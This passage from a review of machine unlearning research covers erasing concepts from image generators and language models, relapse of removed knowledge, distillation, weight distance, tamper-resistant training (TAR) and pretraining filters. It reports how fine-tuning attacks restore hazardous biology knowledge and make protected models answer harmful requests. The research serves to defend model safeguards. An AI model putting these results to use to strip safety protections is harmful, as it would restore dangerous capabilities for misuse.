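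Erasing all the concepts together, starting from the original model each time, did much less harm. But it takes more training, because each new request means erasing all the earlier concepts again. If training time is proportional to the number of concepts, 12 requests take 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 units of training instead of 12.

Lee and colleagues trace the damage to drift, the distance between the current weights and the original ones. Drift grew with every sequential erasure but stayed nearly constant when they erased the concepts together. Sequential erasure still caused much more drift when both approaches had used 2,100 training steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain the difference. Several ways of limiting drift also preserved more of the model's abilities, so drift is probably a cause of the damage.

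Concepts close to the erased one were damaged most. To protect them, Lee and colleagues changed the direction of each update. If the columns of a matrix *C* are the embeddings of related concepts, the projection *P* = *C*(*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹*C*ᵀ isolates the part of a gradient *g* that would affect them. Training subtracts this part and uses *g* − *Pg*. Erasing Van Gogh should then leave the keys and values for Monet almost unchanged. The method preserved related concepts best, and combining it with limits on drift worked better still. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) applies a similar constraint to language models and reports that they keep more of their abilities while forgetting at least as much of the targeted material.

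### Correction when a probe shows reversal

These methods are meant to prevent damage in advance. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) instead describes a method that checks for reversal during training and corrects it when it appears. The method is designed to remove particular training images. After one photograph of a dog is removed, for example, the model should still be able to draw dogs.

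For each image, the program makes four probes. A probe is a noisy copy of the image at a fixed noise level, together with its caption if it has one. The program records the network's noise prediction for each probe before the removal, *y*⁻, and after it, *y*⁺. The difference *d* = *y*⁺ − *y*⁻ is the direction in which the removal moved the prediction. While the model is unlearning a later image, the program runs an old probe again, obtains a new prediction *y* and calculates the margin

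*m* = (*y* − *y*⁺) · *d* / ‖*d*‖.

The margin is zero just after the removal. It becomes negative if the prediction moves back towards its old value, and reaches −‖*d*‖ if the prediction returns all the way. Suppose the removal moved a prediction by 5 units and later training moved it back by 2. Then *m* = −2, and the program adds a penalty of *m*² = 4. If the prediction moves further forward or sideways, the program adds no penalty.

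The training gradient is then

*g* = *g*₀ + clip(*ω*∇*m*²),

where *g*₀ is the gradient for the current removal and *ω* sets the strength of the correction. Since ∇*m*² = 2*m*∇*m* and *m* is negative, a step against this gradient pushes the margin back up towards zero. The clip limits the correction's length to a fraction *ρ* of the length of *g*₀. On Stable Diffusion, *ω* is 0.5 and *ρ* is 0.02. If *m* = −2 and ∇*m* has length 3, the correction has length 0.5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 6. If *g*₀ has length 50, the limit is 1, so the program shrinks the correction to a sixth of its size. The limit stops old removals from blocking the new one, but it also means that a correction may be too weak to stop the reversal.

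At each step the program checks a probe from the most recent removal and, if that shows no reversal, one from an older removal. It makes at most one correction per step. On Stable Diffusion, it saves space by keeping records for only the latest removal and two older ones, chosen because their margins respond to different changes in the weights.

Jeong and colleagues removed 48 memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, in three orders. A removal counted as successful if, at the end of the sequence, none of 16 pictures made from the image's caption was a copy and their average quality was acceptable. Their method succeeded in 142 of 144 removals (98.6%), compared with 132 (91.7%) for ReTrack, the same unlearning method without the probes. In another test, with 30 images in five orders, the rates were 90.7% and 85.3%.

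The form of the check seems to matter. Penalising any change from *y*⁺ gave 92.4% success, hardly better than using no probes. Keeping the most recent records instead of the selected ones gave 93.1%.

A test on a model that generates faces separates removals that failed at once from those that failed later, which final success rates don't. After 50 removals, the average similarity between the reconstructed and the removed faces was higher than just after each removal, by 0.118 with ReTrack and by 0.088 with the probes. The corrections therefore prevented about a quarter of the rebound, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. They added 22% to 28% to the time per request on this model.

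The stored probes are noisy copies of images that somebody wanted deleted, so keeping them could be a problem if the request was a legal one. The program also checks for reversal only while it is removing something else. The calculation doesn't require this, so a developer could run the same check during benign fine-tuning, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test that.

### Erosion and shifting pathways in language models

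Language models clearly lose knowledge over repeated removals. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that sequential removals did more damage than separate ones that achieved the same level of forgetting, and that the damage grew as the requests went on. The paper suggests that earlier rounds have often partly removed the next target already, so a full-strength removal goes too far. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), one removal by gradient ascent barely affected Llama-3-8B, but 25 in a row sharply reduced its accuracy on both forgotten and retained material.

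Reducing the loss of retained knowledge can weaken the removals. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model lost 37.1% of its retained knowledge over four successive removals of news articles. Adding a training term that separates forgotten and retained material inside the model reduced the loss to 3.0%. However, the forgetting score with this term fell from 0.84 in the first round to 0.60 in the fourth, whereas without it the score rose from 0.56 to 1.00.

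The evidence for forgetting reversal is less consistent. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) made 100 successive removal requests to models that read both text and images, each concerning seven invented people with medical reports or employment contracts. For a method called MMUnlearner, accuracy on previously removed people rose by an average of 5.5 points between checkpoints over the full sequence, compared with 2.0 over the first 50 requests. This measure counts falls as zero, so random fluctuation alone would give a positive score. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) tested only five requests and found that later removals only slightly affected earlier ones, while accuracy on retained material declined. Reversal may become visible only over a long sequence of requests.

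One proposed cause of reversal is that removal shifts a behaviour to other pathways in the network. Wu, Cheng and colleagues made this argument in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (August 2026). They applied 20 removal requests, of eight examples each, to LLaMA-7B. Their method, TFR-Net, leaves the weights unchanged and turns down selected channels, the individual outputs of the network's internal layers. At each request, they ranked the channels by relevance to the material being removed. By the last five requests, few of the channels that ranked highest at the start were still near the top. Wu and colleagues conclude that other channels take over the function of the suppressed ones, so forgotten knowledge can return.

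The ranking doesn't establish this, because every request contained new examples, and even an unmodified model may use different channels for different questions. Ranking the channels of the original LLaMA-7B on the same 20 requests would show how much of the shift comes from the questions alone. Testing the first request's examples after each later round would show whether the old knowledge had come back. Wu and colleagues report accuracy on the forget set as a whole, which can fall even while a few early targets return.

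Their evidence that suppression uses up the network is more direct, since the number of disabled channels grew over the sequence. TFR-Net turns some channels back on if they matter for retained material and have shown little connection with anything removed. If a round harms performance on retained data too much, TFR-Net cancels it. On a combined score for forgetting and retained ability, TFR-Net averaged 59.4 across three datasets, compared with 51.0 for the best alternative. On yes-or-no questions, it reduced accuracy on the forget set to 55% by the last request, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

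### What to record after each round

An evaluation over many rounds has to record each earlier target separately, because an average can hide the full return of one. In a loop such as Adaptive Unlearning, which corrects a single behaviour, the earlier targets are the prompts from previous rounds, including those the loop has since reworded. For a bias, the record should also show the direction of any change, because a correction can overshoot.

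Retained ability needs to be measured separately, on both material closely related to the target and unrelated tasks. After 100 requests in ICU-Bench, a method called MANU had reduced Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the latest targets from 89.1% to 21.8%, but accuracy on people the model was supposed to remember had also fallen, from 88.1% to 25.2%. Measuring only the targets would have made the method look successful.

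The third thing to record is how much training time, storage and testing each round takes. If each round adds one target, testing every target after every round takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tests over 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues saved time by measuring retained ability only after every tenth request. Jeong and colleagues store a fixed number of records, which keeps the amount of checking roughly constant, but most old removals then have no probe of their own, so finding out whether they have held requires testing every target.

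## Can one deeper removal replace repeated correction?

Each round of correction can damage some of a model's abilities or undo an earlier round, so a single lasting removal would be better. If anyone can download a model's weights, a single removal is also the only option, because the developer can't correct copies on other people's computers. Paraphrasing the forget set and training on half-finished bad responses, as PEARL does, both make a removal last longer, but neither is designed to remove the old behaviour from the weights. Other researchers have tried more drastic measures.

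### Distillation into new weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make smaller and cheaper models. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it should not pick up knowledge that remains in the teacher but no longer appears in those outputs.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether perfect outputs are enough to make unlearning last. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone to show what ideal unlearning of Korean would produce. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They gave the same training to a model with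 random starting weights.

All three models now behaved almost identically. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model regained the language quickly. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened with models that were meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Since the outputs had matched, the difference must have come from the weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that removal can leave the mechanism behind a behaviour intact.

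In practice, a developer has no ideal model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used teachers that had unlearned the material by ordinary methods, and distilled them into students that started with random weights. The students relearned the material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. On arithmetic, distillation worked less well with a poorer teacher, which kept 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, than with one that scored 80% and 1.3%.

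#### Trading compute for durability

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets

new weight = (1 − *α*) × old weight + *αβ* × random noise.

With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the material it should keep, or has made one pass through the pretraining data.

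A higher *α* destroys more of the original network but makes the repair longer. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the compute used. For arithmetic, meaningful gains appeared only at *α* = 0.55 or higher. At its strongest, UNDO made models as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That is still a lot of compute, but a developer who already plans to distil a model would need little extra.

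The results were weaker when the researchers removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an existing model. A light version of UNDO (*α* = 0.25, without noise) slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores on MMLU were 4.88% lower on average. Other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

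The distillation experiments tested knowledge and skills, and habits may be harder to keep out of the student. Subliminal learning could pass habits from teacher to student, but it works most reliably when both started from the same model, so a student that starts with random weights should be fairly safe. UNDO's student starts as a damaged copy of its teacher, so it may be more likely to pick up the teacher's habits.

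### Distance from the original weights

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) looked for a property of the weights that predicts whether unlearning will last. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain for comparison. In one experiment, the classifiers had to unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The test needed unusual pictures because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has trained on that picture.

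A classifier retrained without the 500 pictures recognised slightly under half of them, and classifiers treated with several unlearning methods scored about the same. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for ten passes through the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. The unlearned classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained classifier's hardly changed.

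The methods that failed this way had barely moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original weights *θ*₀ and the unlearned weights *θ*₁, and found that greater distance generally went with greater resistance. They also tested classifiers along the line between the two, with weights

(1 − *t*)*θ*₀ + *tθ*₁, for *t* from 0 to 1.

Performance collapsed partway along the line between the original classifier and the retrained one, forming a barrier. There was no such barrier for the easily reversed methods.

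This plausibly matters because fine-tuning takes small steps that reduce the error. The original weights already fit the retain set very well, so if they are close by and performance stays good all the way there, training can easily return to them and restore the forgotten pictures. With a barrier in between, training would first have to make the model worse, so it is more likely to end at different weights. This explanation also fits the small networks in which later training reversed the movement made by erasure.

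The researchers then designed methods to increase the separation. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights during unlearning. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third method, CBFT, creates a barrier by making the model halfway along the line perform badly. It was less effective, apparently because it left the weights fairly close to the original. Distance therefore seems to predict resistance to relearning better than a barrier does.

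However, how far the weights move can't be the whole explanation. Swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights without changing what the network computes, so it would relearn just as quickly. The movement has to disrupt whatever supports the forgotten material, and adding noise everywhere is a crude way to do that. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) goes further by repeatedly blending the weights with random ones, which after enough rounds amounts to starting from scratch.

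The methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Moving far from the original weights can harm the rest of the model, as repeated erasure can in image generators. Siddiqui and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it remains uncertain how well this distance predicts durability in generative models.

### Training against future fine-tuning

A developer can also rehearse later fine-tuning while making the removal. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind called TAR. It starts with a model that has already unlearned the material and uses two nested loops:

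1. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how well the removal has survived in that copy.
3. In the outer loop, it adjusts the real model so that the removal will survive the next simulated attack better, while preserving its performance on other material.
4. It discards the copy and repeats the process, 750 times in the main experiments.

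If *θ* stands for the model's weights and *a* for the change an attack makes to them, training minimises

*λ*₁ × average of *L*(removal, at *θ* + *a*) + *λ*₂ × *L*(retained ability, at *θ*).

The change *a* depends on *θ*, but tracing that dependence through all 64 steps would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats *a* as fixed, calculates the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it to *θ*.

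The result depended on how survival was measured. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for giving the attacker a high error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. Rewarding uncertain predictions on the hazardous text worked better and eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

The table gives their results for biology on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The figures after attack are averages over 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long.

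| Method | General knowledge | Hazardous biology before attack | Hazardous biology after attack | Relapse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | |
| Representation misdirection | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 86% |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 17% |

Across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and learning rates it hadn't been trained against. TAR had a smaller benefit when used to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

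Later evaluations were less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) excludes TAR as a baseline, citing two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR added no resistance in their image classifiers.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by TAR and four other defences. They searched for effective settings for each attack instead of fixing them in advance. For every model, at least one attack made it much more willing to answer harmful requests while lowering its score on a general test by at most 10%. These results concern refusals, so they don't directly retest TAR's figures for biology. But they suggest why a defence's first results can be too optimistic, since it may withstand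 the settings its designers tried and fail under others. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

More recent methods haven't settled the question. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (2026), Tian and Zhou train against disturbances to the parts of the model most involved in hazardous knowledge. Their method outperformed competing methods, but they fine-tuned on at most 50 examples. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits that may rule out some approaches to protecting open models, and describes cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture as more promising.

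### Filtering the pretraining data

Removal is unnecessary if the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. Documents with fewer than two matches, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier can then select which of the rest to remove, using less than 1% as much compute as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more matches, about 8% of the pretraining set.

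The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted fine-tuning on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't increase their hazardous knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

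O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone equipped to run 100 could probably run thousands. Suitable data may be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests, which supplied the text for the attack, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer. The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about biology. This had no clear benefit and often raised scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject.

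#### Knowledge and conduct

Filtering training data seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a small share of documents, and a model not trained on those documents is unlikely to infer it. Rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request does not depend on such facts, so a model can learn either from ordinary text.

O'Brien and colleagues offer this hypothesis to explain conflicting results. Two other groups filtered toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of the groups, filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either. A model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

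Many behaviours that developers want to remove are matters of conduct. A pretraining filter wouldn't have changed the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins. A tendency to draw nurses as women can come from a huge number of pictures that are individually unobjectionable. Removing them all would leave the model with few pictures of nurses, so the developer would need to change the balance of the data instead.

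### How the methods compare with repeated correction

| Approach | What the developer must know | Main cost | What is left if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filter | The subject, before training starts | Little extra compute, but a new model for every later addition | A model that can learn the material from new text or use it from a prompt |
| Distillation after unlearning | The subject, before distillation | 60–80% of the compute for retraining, at full strength | Whatever the teacher still showed, and more of the old machinery if the damage was light |
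| Moving the weights | Examples to forget and to retain | Lower accuracy on other material | Machinery that the movement didn't disrupt |
| TAR | The subject and the likely kinds of fine-tuning | About 10 points of general knowledge | Knowledge that an unrehearsed attack may recover |
| Repeated correction | Inputs that elicit the behaviour, including ones found after release | Searching, training and testing in every round | A relapse that the developer can correct while still in control of the weights |

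The choice between one deep removal and repeated correction depends most on who controls the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct new failures as they appear. Once it publishes the weights, it can still release a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. In that case, a deep removal before publication is worth doing even if it has major drawbacks.

One removal can't easily replace repeated correction in a hosted model, because the developer can't know every future target. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) note in *BLADE* that new removal requests, policy changes and safety incidents arrive throughout a model's life. Their method puts the changes in LoRA adapters and alternates between forgetting the target material and repairing the material to keep. It remained stable over four successive removals of news articles, while the strongest competing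 method collapsed. Switching off the adapters restores the original model, so a developer can reverse a mistake, but an attacker who obtained the adapters as separate files could also undo the removals.

Running a full distillation after every request would be impractical because, if each took 70% as much compute as retraining, ten would take as much as training seven new models. A developer could instead correct failures as they appear, which takes little compute, then distil the corrected model before the next release. The corrections would deal with known failures, and distillation might remove the underlying mechanisms that the corrections had only suppressed. The distilled model would still copy any failure that the corrected model showed on the distillation data. Lee and colleagues' results make this combination promising, but they didn't test it with repeated corrections.

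None of these studies compares a deep removal with repeated correction of the same behaviour using the same amount of compute. The evidence for distillation, weight distance and filtering comes from languages, arithmetic, picture labels and hazardous knowledge, whereas Adaptive Unlearning corrected invented package names. The results for deep removal aren't comparable with one another either, because 10,000 training steps on biology texts, 500 on Korean and ten passes through retained pictures are very different tests.
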